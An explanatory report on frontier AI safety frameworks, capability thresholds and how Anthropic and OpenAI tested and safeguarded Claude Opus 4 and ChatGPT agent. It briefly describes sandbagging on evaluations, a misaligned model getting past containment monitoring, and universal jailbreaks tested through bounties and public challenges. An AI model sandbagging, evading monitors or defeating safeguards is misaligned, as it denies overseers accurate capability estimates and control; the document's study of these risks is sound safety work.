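# What AI developers should do when a model is close to a dangerous capability threshold

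## Capability thresholds and the choices a developer has before one is reached

A capability threshold is a predefined level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer says it will apply stronger safeguards. These abilities could lead to harm on a very large scale. Examples are helping a person without specialist training make a biological weapon and breaking into well-defended computer systems without human direction. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable models list their thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies that also set out what follows when a model reaches one. The safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, limiting who may use it, monitoring, and using classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers and block or reroute those judged dangerous. They also include protecting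 the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it, against theft.

Developers have found that they sometimes cannot tell whether a model is above or below a dangerous capability threshold, and a more capable model may arrive before they find out. Their decisions in that period matter because strong safeguards take time to build and some of the harms that such capabilities could cause are irreversible.

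### How an if-then commitment works

A capability threshold carries a conditional promise. The Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to put them in place. Before a developer can use such a promise, someone has to define the capability precisely enough to recognise it, devise a test for it, and decide which safeguard must be ready.

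The primer gives the example of a model that can act as an expert adviser on weapons of mass destruction, guiding a malicious person step by step until they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may offer such a model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting this advice. It must also store the weights where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them, because someone who has the weights and can retrain the model can undo its refusal training. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model, or even keep it. This probably means pausing development once there are warning signs, so even in the simplest version some of the duties begin before the model reaches the threshold.

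Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about AI can accept the same promise. Someone who expects dangerous models soon gets safeguards by the time they arrive, while someone who thinks the danger is remote expects to need little more than testing. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made this argument in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), but said the tests must be accurate enough for it to hold. It also worried about tests that "constantly sound false alarms".

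Real thresholds are more specific than the example. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology if it gives novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis process without human intervention. OpenAI measures the help to novices as uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other tools. Its baseline is the tools available in 2021, so a model could count as High while adding little to what a rival's chatbot already offers.

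Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) draws a similar distinction. Its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training. The higher one covers models that can replace the experts, perhaps a few hundred people, whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

### From the first policies to current frameworks

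Anthropic (2023) published the first company policy of this type on 19 September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, wrote that a good policy should cover the dangerous capabilities, the tests, the protections, whether the developer is prepared to pause if protections fall behind the model's capabilities, and how outsiders can check that the developer keeps its commitments. METR presented such policies as a first step that companies could take themselves, and expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

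OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which graded models' risk from low to critical. OpenAI committed to release only models graded medium or below after safeguards were applied, and to develop further only those graded high or below. Google DeepMind adopted a similar framework within months, but at first left the safeguards for each threshold to be decided case by case.

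Governments then took up the idea. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which Britain and South Korea announced that May, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to assess whether a model had breached them, "including monitoring how close a model or system is to such a breach". They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risk below the thresholds. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

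The resulting frameworks vary a good deal. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve of them. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven included an intention to test for a model's full capabilities, and without such testing a threshold means little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers against 65 criteria taken from risk management standards in AI and other industries, partly because lawmakers were by then drawing on the frameworks. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, credited five large developers with fuller frameworks but judged that these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or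 clarity about who makes decisions.

Developers keep revising their safety policies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic replaced its original promise to pause if safeguards were not ready in February 2026. Anthropic's policy now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document for its legal duties in California and the European Union but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. By August the company was rewriting the framework too, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

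### How developers judge closeness

Nobody can run the experiment that would show conclusively whether a model helps novices make and release biological weapons. Researchers would have to recruit determined people with no relevant expertise, give some of them equipment and the model, give a control group the same equipment without the model, and count how many in each group made and released a weapon. Every real test only approximates this experiment, and the closer approximations are slower and more expensive.

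Uplift trials with human participants are the closest tests of a dangerous capability. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes a version in which people attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the dangerous process, using a harmless substitute such as a pathogen that does not spread between humans. Researchers can also have a human expert play the part of a future model, answering one group's questions over chat while another group works alone. This shows where expert advice helps most, and the transcripts supply questions for cheaper tests, but it does not measure what any existing model can do.

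Automated benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks that a computer can score in large numbers, are the cheapest tests. OpenAI runs them on every model its framework covers before release, and sets in advance the scores that would indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. If the results leave doubt, its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, can ask for a deeper investigation. That may include expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, as well as laboratory studies or assessments by outside organisations. The committee judges all the evidence together and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

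Developers also test versions of a model without refusal training, or with almost all of its effects removed. A released model may score badly on a biology test because it declines to answer, even though someone who bypasses the refusals or steals the weights could still get the knowledge. Tests on the released version measure the model and its safeguards together, so to learn whether the model needs the safeguards, a developer has to test it without them.

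Even then, the score depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's best performance. This process, called elicitation, includes better instructions, extra training on the relevant task, more computing time per answer, and scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. Weak elicitation makes a capable model look incapable. People also keep finding better techniques after release, so users may be able to get more from a model even if its weights stay the same. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted by METR, called for a new full assessment after six months' worth of such improvements.

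A harder problem is sandbagging, where a model performs differently in a test than it would in real conditions. OpenAI's approach is to either find an elicitation method that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. A test can also overstate a model's ability if the model memorised similar problems during training.

### Ruling out a threshold and confirming it

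Most quick tests are deliberately easier than the real task. Anyone who can coach a novice through making a weapon should be able to answer hard questions about laboratory methods, so a model is probably below the threshold if it fails such questions after a serious attempt to elicit its best performance. A model that passes may still be unable to diagnose a failed experiment or guide a beginner through weeks of work, so passing doesn't show that it has reached the threshold.

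So a developer that cannot rule out a threshold still does not know whether the model has the ability. Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity" and reported being in it for biology. Its models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company also supported an extensive trial in a wet laboratory, where people do physical experiments, but that did not resolve the question either. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

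On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September, it had run more tests and concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. The August announcement would still have been accurate if those tests had shown that Astra did not meet it.

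The developer has to decide which of these findings should trigger its safeguards. If it waits for confirmation that a model has crossed a threshold, several generations of models may pass first. If it acts whenever it cannot rule that out, it will act early, perhaps very early, because models soon start passing the easy tests. A common compromise is to set a buffer by acting when a model reaches a test result somewhat short of the dangerous level. How wide the buffer needs to be depends on how fast models improve between tests.

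### When a safeguard is due

A developer may need to have a safeguard in place during training, before its own staff and systems start using the model, or before it releases the model to customers. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets different requirements for each of these stages.

| Threshold | During development | Before large-scale internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, biology and chemistry | Security controls | No further requirement listed | Safeguards against misuse |
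| High, cybersecurity | Security controls | Safeguards against a misaligned model | Safeguards against misuse |
| High, AI self-improvement | Security controls | No further requirement listed | No further requirement listed |
| Critical, any area | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Covered by the halt | Covered by the halt |

Security comes first because weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. Internal use adds a different danger, because a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could do damage inside the company without a malicious customer. A misaligned model with strong hacking skills might also get past the monitoring meant to contain it. Google DeepMind's framework, as METR quotes it, reflects this difference. The company reviews its safety case, the argument that risk is acceptably low, before external release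 for misuse thresholds, and also before large-scale internal use for thresholds on automated AI research.

METR took a stricter position in 2023, holding that a developer that could not stop users from getting help with biological weapons should also withhold the model from its own staff. Developers have since given more attention to risks that arise before release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote of growing risks from developing and testing models internally, and of strengthening its monitoring and containment at all stages of training. A company that tests thoroughly only in the last weeks before a launch will discover a dangerous capability too late to meet any obligation that applied during training.

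### Why timing is hard

Lead time is the time a developer needs to build, test and switch on the safeguards that a threshold requires. Suppose a classifier takes six months and the developer's models will gain the dangerous ability in four. If work begins only when tests confirm the ability, the developer will have a dangerous model for six months without the classifier. If work begins today, the classifier will still be two months late, and the developer will have to manage the risk in some other way during that time or slow down.

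Nobody knows how long some safeguards will take to develop. Anthropic cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most cyber-capable institutions is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. OpenAI's rule for Critical models had a similar gap when it was written in 2025. The company had not yet specified safeguards for those models, so the rule could only require a halt.

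Acting early also has drawbacks. METR expected the abilities that matter for biological weapons to arrive together with very beneficial ones, such as medical research, so a classifier strict enough to stop an attacker will also stop some scientists. Anthropic tries to limit this problem by exempting trusted users from its classifiers. Monitoring also takes computing power, and Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new system at about 20%.

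Acting too late can do far more harm than acting too early. A developer can loosen an overcautious classifier the following week, but it cannot recall stolen weights or undo an attack. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even a small probability of such a harm can justify an expensive precaution, but nobody has a good estimate of how small the probability is. Because the developer pays for the precaution while other people would suffer most of the harm, there is also reason to doubt that a company left to itself will weigh the two correctly.

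### What a developer can do

Before a crossing, a developer has roughly eight options, most of which it can combine.

- Test more often. Checks during training and after improvements in elicitation shorten the time in which a model can cross a threshold unnoticed, though they protect nobody by themselves.
- Build safeguards early. OpenAI promises to start work once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding, which uses up some of the lead time before the safeguards are due.
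- Activate safeguards as a precaution. The developer applies the protections of the higher level while still unsure that the model needs them, and accepts that it may be blocking legitimate work for nothing.
- Restrict access. It can limit the model to vetted users, or hand dangerous subjects to a weaker model, and widen access as evidence comes in.
- Remove the capability. It can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data or erase it afterwards, at some cost to neighbouring fields of legitimate research.
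- Slow or pause. This can mean delaying a release, stopping internal use or halting training, and it buys time for the other measures while competitors carry on.
- Tell governments or the public. A warning lets others prepare their defences, but it may come with little proof, and too much detail could help attackers.
- Go on as before. This is reasonable when good tests put the model well below the threshold; when they are inconclusive, it amounts to a bet that the model lacks the ability.

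The usual argument for continuing is that if a careful company stops while careless ones go on, the careless ones will set the pace. In 2023, METR allowed that a developer might keep scaling up its models if it judged the risk from others unacceptably high and had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state that its own work was no longer safe. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a narrower exception. If another company releases a model at one of these thresholds without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that this does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, that it says publicly what it is doing, and that its safeguards stay stronger than the other company's.

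## Anthropic and Claude Opus 4, May 2025: safeguards applied before the threshold was confirmed

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. It applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to Opus 4, the first time it had used them, and its baseline ASL-2 safeguards to Sonnet 4. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 for models whose ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons was above a set threshold. The company could no longer show that Opus 4 was below that threshold, though it had not established that the model was above it.

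### The threshold and the judgment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which had taken effect eight days earlier, named the threshold CBRN-3. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. The comparison is with what the same people could do with the online resources of 2023, supposing that they have funding and up to a year but no specialist expertise. The next threshold, CBRN-4, concerns help to state weapons programmes. A model would reach it by enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to perform roughly like a world-class state programme. (Anthropic's thresholds of 2026, CB-1 and CB-2, have since taken the place of these two.)

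Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which reports the safety tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, states that "we cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks for Claude Opus 4". Anthropic had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, the next set of safeguards, and called its use of ASL-3 precautionary and provisional. It ruled out the need for either level for Sonnet 4.

The policy required Anthropic to show that a model was safe enough for baseline safeguards. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Once the tests had failed to rule out CBRN-3, Anthropic therefore had to apply ASL-3 under its own rules, but it had already chosen to do so voluntarily. After releasing its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, the company resolved to launch its next most advanced model under ASL-3 even if it had not yet found that the model needed it.

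An internal team ran the tests and wrote a report, and a second team criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then made the decision. The public learned of the decision on the day of the release.

### The evidence about Opus 4

Most of the tests on Opus 4 were what Anthropic calls rule-out tests, which can show that a model is below the threshold but can't confirm that it has crossed it. Confirming that takes rule-in tests, which usually need human participants and much more work. Nearly all the tests were about biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests itself and relied on British and American government institutes for them. The US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency assessed nuclear and radiological risks.

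The closest test to realistic conditions was a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic hired outside participants, put them in groups of eight to ten, and gave them up to two days to write a detailed plan. A control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use one of the Claude models with its safeguards removed. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps.

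The control group scored 25% ± 13 percentage points on average, compared with 63% ± 13 for the group with Opus 4 and 42% ± 11 for the group with Sonnet 4. Uplift, which is a group's score divided by the control group's, was 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an uplift of 1.53 in an earlier round of testing. Anthropic's threat analysis had indicated that risk would remain acceptable with an uplift of up to 2.8, and that an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk.

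Opus 4 passed because its uplift of 2.53 was below Anthropic's lower line of 2.8. Anthropic nonetheless judged the result too close to rule out the threshold, and the error ranges support that judgment, since groups of eight to ten people are too small to distinguish 2.53 from 2.8. If the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 2.86, above the line. With both scores at the far ends of their ranges, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3, though errors that large in opposite directions are unlikely.

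The upper line had a different problem, which was that no model could have reached it in this trial. The control group scored 25% and nobody can score above 100%, so the uplift could be at most 4, and the line was at 5. Anthropic gave a raw uplift of 0.8 as an alternative, and if that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was out of reach too. The trial could therefore have helped to rule out the dangerous capability in Opus 4, but could hardly have confirmed it.

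Even the best plans fell short of what making a weapon would require, and every participant, including those with Opus 4, made at least one critical error. Anthropic also regards written plans as a much weaker proxy for actually making a weapon, which takes materials, persistence and practical laboratory skill. It still used a similar threshold, to be cautious.

The other biology tests pointed in different directions.

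| Test | Line set by Anthropic | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with participants | Up to 2.8× acceptable; 5× or more significant risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
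| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close on three |

In the long virology tasks, the model worked through several stages with software tools and was scored on its best results over five attempts. On the first task, Opus 4 exceeded the score Anthropic had set for ruling the threshold in. It did slightly worse than its predecessor on the questions about weapons, though Anthropic considered the human grading of that test unreliable. The questions with images were no longer informative because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the experts on them. Deloitte's staff also spent three days trying to get dangerous help from the models. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process but still made errors that would have caused many attackers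 to fail.

Together, these results justify the verdict on Opus 4. The verdict on Sonnet 4 seems less well supported, because both of its virology scores fell in the range where Anthropic's scheme called for more evaluation. Anthropic relied on Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 resembled its predecessor, and on the planning trial, which used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model.

The evidence against the higher threshold was also weaker than "ruling out" suggests. One outside expert talked to the model for two days and thought it unlikely to give experts much help. On four of six computational biology tasks, all the models scored clearly below the rule-out line. On a set of unusual biology questions, Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.41, but the error ranges were too wide to distinguish them. Anthropic treated this as only weak evidence, since a series of small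 improvements could take models past a threshold without any one of them standing out. It also called its account of the state-level threat preliminary. The conclusion is reasonable because all of this evidence pointed the same way, but much of it compared Opus 4 with the previous model instead of measuring how far it was from CBRN-4.

Laboratory evidence was scarcer still. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no measurable difference, but everyone did surprisingly well. The pilot was too small to support firm conclusions about uplift, though it gave some reason to doubt that a lack of practical skill would stop most novices.

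### What Anthropic switched on

ASL-3 has two parts, one against misuse of the model by its users and one against theft of its weights.

The first part aimed to make universal jailbreaks rare. Anthropic uses this term for ways of prompting a model that defeat its safeguards on nearly every question. After consulting biosecurity specialists, Anthropic concluded that a novice would need sustained guidance, with dozens of questions over weeks or months, and would therefore need a universal jailbreak to get past the model's refusals. The new measures did not target single facts that anyone can look up.

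Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main barrier as a set of real-time classifiers that block only a narrow range of content. To train them, Anthropic specified which uses were prohibited, which were permissible but close to the threat, and which were plainly harmless, then generated synthetic examples of each. At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

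Anthropic backed up the classifiers with a programme for finding and fixing jailbreaks. Slower, more powerful monitors scanned past traffic, contractors watched forums and black markets, and a bounty scheme paid outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimated that the company could often fix a jailbreak within one to ten days. In one experiment, retraining a classifier on variations of known attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%.

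The best evidence that the classifiers work came from a public challenge in which people tried to get past an earlier version and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, four succeeded on all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. Anthropic warned that the Opus 4 classifiers might be easier to bypass because they were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests. In automated tests, however, the release candidate blocked 98.3% of a stored set of attacks, compared with 93.1% for a system that had withstood thousands of hours of human attempts.

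The policy required a model to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it, which Anthropic interpreted as requiring significant obstacles on the likeliest paths to harm. Under that interpretation, it could accept a forecast that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would exist on no more than one day in every five to ten. It would treat any period in which the output classifiers failed and let harmful answers through as somewhat worse than such a day. A stricter reader might not call this robust, but before these classifiers, anyone could find a working universal jailbreak for most models with a web search.

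Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. An employee who wanted access had to use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. Company computers could run only approved software. The most unusual control limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are a very large file, so at that speed a thief would need a long time to copy them, which gives the company a chance to notice. The standard covered attacks by criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not by states that target Anthropic specifically.

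### Why early activation was affordable

Anthropic had published plans for most of this in October 2024, seven months before it released Opus 4. The plans included classifiers on inputs and outputs, slower monitoring, exemptions for vetted users, a procedure for repairing jailbreaks and two-person control of the weights. After Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, the company went further because it wanted the protections ready before they were required and expected to need practice. It then ran a bounty scheme to test the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did not require them, and found weaknesses before it had to rely on them.

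By May, therefore, most of the lead time had passed. The remaining drawbacks were extra computing, which Anthropic described as moderate, and some blocking of legitimate work. When Anthropic retrained a classifier in the experiment on repairing jailbreaks, the share of questions wrongly blocked in one set of advanced but harmless biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

Being unprepared would have been far worse for Anthropic. Its policy at the time allowed temporary measures that gave equal protection, such as sending biology questions to a weaker model. If those fell short, the company would have to withdraw the model or, if the weights were not secure enough, delete them. It would also have to pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause.

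### The argument for precautionary activation, and its limits

Precautionary activation lets a developer release a model near a threshold with stronger safeguards while it keeps testing whether the model needs them. The developer can relax the safeguards if the model doesn't need them. Requiring a settled answer before applying them would force the developer either to hold the model back for months or to release it with safeguards that may be too weak. Releasing the model also exposes the stronger safeguards to real traffic and outside attacks, which show where they fail. Anthropic said it expected the first version of its safeguards to be imperfect. Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks on the web.

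A simple inequality shows when the argument works. Let *p* be the probability that the model is above the threshold, *H* the harm to expect if it is above and has only the weaker safeguards, *r* the share of that harm which the stronger safeguards would prevent, and *C* their cost. Early activation is worthwhile when

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*.

If *C* is small and *H* is very large, the inequality holds whether *p* is 5% or 50%, so the developer can act without a precise estimate of *p*. If the safeguards do not exist yet, *C* includes months of delay or a halt to training. Whether the inequality holds then depends on *p* and *H*, which nobody can estimate well.

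The approach therefore works best when the safeguards are already built, as they were for Opus 4. Anthropic could not have done the same if its tests had failed to rule out CBRN-4, because it had no finished set of safeguards for that level. In its policy, it said only that it expected to require ASL-4 safeguards for CBRN-4 and would describe them later. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had put ASL-3 in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company" but acknowledged that this might not hold for higher levels.

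A second example is Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that the model had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said it was increasingly hard to rule out with confidence that it had. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to write a case addressing the danger of it pursuing its own aims. Anthropic had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Such a report takes weeks of staff time and doesn't block any customers, so this precaution was also easy to take.

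The value of *r* deserves as much attention as the cost, because a precaution prevents less harm if attackers can get the same help from a rival's model without comparable safeguards. One critic of Anthropic thought that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to be above the threshold, and had much weaker protection. If Opus 4 was above the threshold, Anthropic was finding the flaws in its classifiers while selling a dangerous model. The trial run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the better example to follow, because mistakes there mattered less.

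### The change to the security standard

The loudest objection in May 2025 was that Anthropic had narrowed its policy's ASL-3 security standard on 14 May, eight days before announcing that it was meeting the standard. Until then, the only insiders the standard did not require protection against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", a category that covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic called this "a minor revision, amending a footnote".

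Critics doubted that the change was minor. Nobody outside the company knew how many employees had such access, and it might have been a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a standard that excludes those employees may also offer less protection against outsiders. The timing raised a further concern, because ASL-3 security was due as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold, and the weights of Opus 4 existed before the release. If the company's defences met only the narrower standard, it might have breached the wider one for a time.

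Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's list of changes. It argued that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards, that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to cause this, and that the few employees who could steal the weights hardly alter the risk. This is a fair argument about amateurs with biology degrees, but it depends on the thief keeping the model to themselves. Someone might steal a valuable model for commercial reasons and later let it spread. In its report on safeguards, Anthropic judged this unlikely, partly because the weights were hard to steal, but that difficulty depends on the security standard it had just relaxed.

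No evidence has emerged that Anthropic broke its policy. It may have met the older standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or a late security review may have led to the change. The company published the amendment with a marked-up copy, but outsiders could not check which explanation was true. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, pointed to the underlying weakness that Anthropic judged its own compliance. The policy provided for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. A developer that needs to change a standard shortly before relying on it could answer most of this criticism by publishing an independent assessment of its compliance with both the old and new versions.

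Lovely also complained that Anthropic had not kept its 2023 promise to define ASL-4, including the test results that would warn of it, by the time it reached ASL-3. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was out of date and that the current one contained thresholds for the next level. Anthropic had recorded in March 2025 that it was dropping the promise to define the next level's tests in advance, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat steps. That may be true, but keeping the promise would have been useful here. Anthropic had to show that Opus 4 was well below CBRN-4, and some of the tests it used to do so had no agreed passing score.

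### A precaution that may never prove necessary

When it released Opus 4, Anthropic said it would keep evaluating the model and might remove or adjust the safeguards if the model proved to be below the threshold. The announcement set no date or test result for that decision. Nine months later, the company was still in its "zone of ambiguity" over biology and had newer, stronger models to assess, so an answer about Opus 4 would have had little practical use by then.

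A precaution should be judged on what the developer knew at the time, not on whether the threshold was later confirmed. In May 2025, Anthropic had a model that more than doubled novices' scores and safeguards that were ready to use. If nobody uses Opus 4 to make a weapon, it will be hard to tell from outside whether the classifiers stopped someone or there was nobody to stop.

Because Anthropic had not confirmed that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, it could offer little justification to a biologist whose work the classifier blocked. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act, but it found that its own uncertainty weakened the case. A company can justify safeguards on its own product by saying that it cannot rule out a danger, but it will struggle to get a law passed, or persuade a rival to accept the same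 burdens, on that basis alone.

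## OpenAI's public warnings of 2025: biology in June, cyberattack in December

Anthropic announced its decision on Claude Opus 4 the day it released the model, whereas OpenAI gave two warnings in advance. On 18 June 2025, OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach its High threshold in biology. On 10 December, it said it was planning as though each new model might reach High in cybersecurity. It first treated a model as High in biology 29 days after the first warning, and as High in cybersecurity 57 days after the second.

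### The biology forecast

OpenAI had already made the biology forecast in less visible places. On 25 February it published its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) for a tool that carries out long research tasks on the web. In it, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross that line in the near future. It also urged others to prepare, for example by improving the physical security of dangerous materials. OpenAI repeated the forecast almost word for word in April when it released o3, a reasoning model that it rated below High.

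In June, OpenAI published the forecast on a page of its own, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), but gave no date, probability or model name. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, was slightly more specific. He told Axios, in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, that he expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach the High level.

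OpenAI gave few grounds for its warning in the post. It named abilities such as reasoning over biological data and guiding laboratory experiments, which help drug researchers and could also help people with little expertise recreate a known threat. It admitted that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. The numbers were in the system card for o3, and they fit the description "on the cusp" fairly well. On questions about practical know-how that is hard to find in writing, o3 beat the score of an expert at the 80th percentile (63%) but not the experts' consensus score (80%).

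Most of the post described OpenAI's preparations. OpenAI was training its models to refuse plainly harmful requests and to answer questions on dual-use topics, such as genetic engineering, only in general terms. Monitors on all its products blocked suspicious answers and could pass a conversation to human reviewers, who could suspend the account or, in extreme cases, tell the police. OpenAI had also paired biologists with specialists in breaking safeguards, because few people have both skills. It had already applied early versions of these measures to o3, which did not require them, and used the experience to fix problems in its human review. Anthropic had done much the same with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

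OpenAI also said it was acting before anyone had been harmed because it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before settling on safeguards. Hardly anyone would defend waiting for an attack, and OpenAI's statement leaves open the harder question of how much evidence short of one should be enough. It does rule out the argument that existing safeguards are adequate because no attack has happened yet. Biological attacks are so rare that years could pass without one even if the safeguards didn't work, and the first could kill thousands of people. Cyberattacks, by contrast, happen all the time, so OpenAI could study past incidents to work out which skills a severe one requires.

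### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can do web research, operate a browser and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) records that the company treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, though it lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and the agent was somewhat better. OpenAI was acting on a point Anthropic had made about Opus 4 and its higher threshold, that small improvements add up.

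The improvement was uneven. The agent did no better than earlier models on questions about failed virology experiments. It scored higher than OpenAI's other models on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but lower than the median expert. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, found the clearest gains on tasks that require searching many sources. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of this type, while o3 had averaged 1.5.

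Seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that had no refusal training. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. An inexperienced user would still need laboratory skill and judgment, and the model's mistakes could waste months of work for even a semi-experienced person.

OpenAI also ran a trial with novices, mostly contractors trained in sciences other than biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes on making biological agents, one with only search engines and the other with ChatGPT agent as well. For one biological agent, the average score was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. For the other, it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with. OpenAI had designed the trial to detect only a large effect, and found none. The result is weak evidence about what the model could do without safeguards, because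 participants used a pre-release version of the product and OpenAI counted the trial as a test of its safeguards.

This makes the precaution easy to defend, but the April rating of o3 harder to justify. The agent matched o3 on most tests, so if OpenAI could not rule out High for the agent in July, it must have had weak grounds for placing o3 below High. The agent does search better, but that modest difference is a weak basis for rating the two differently.

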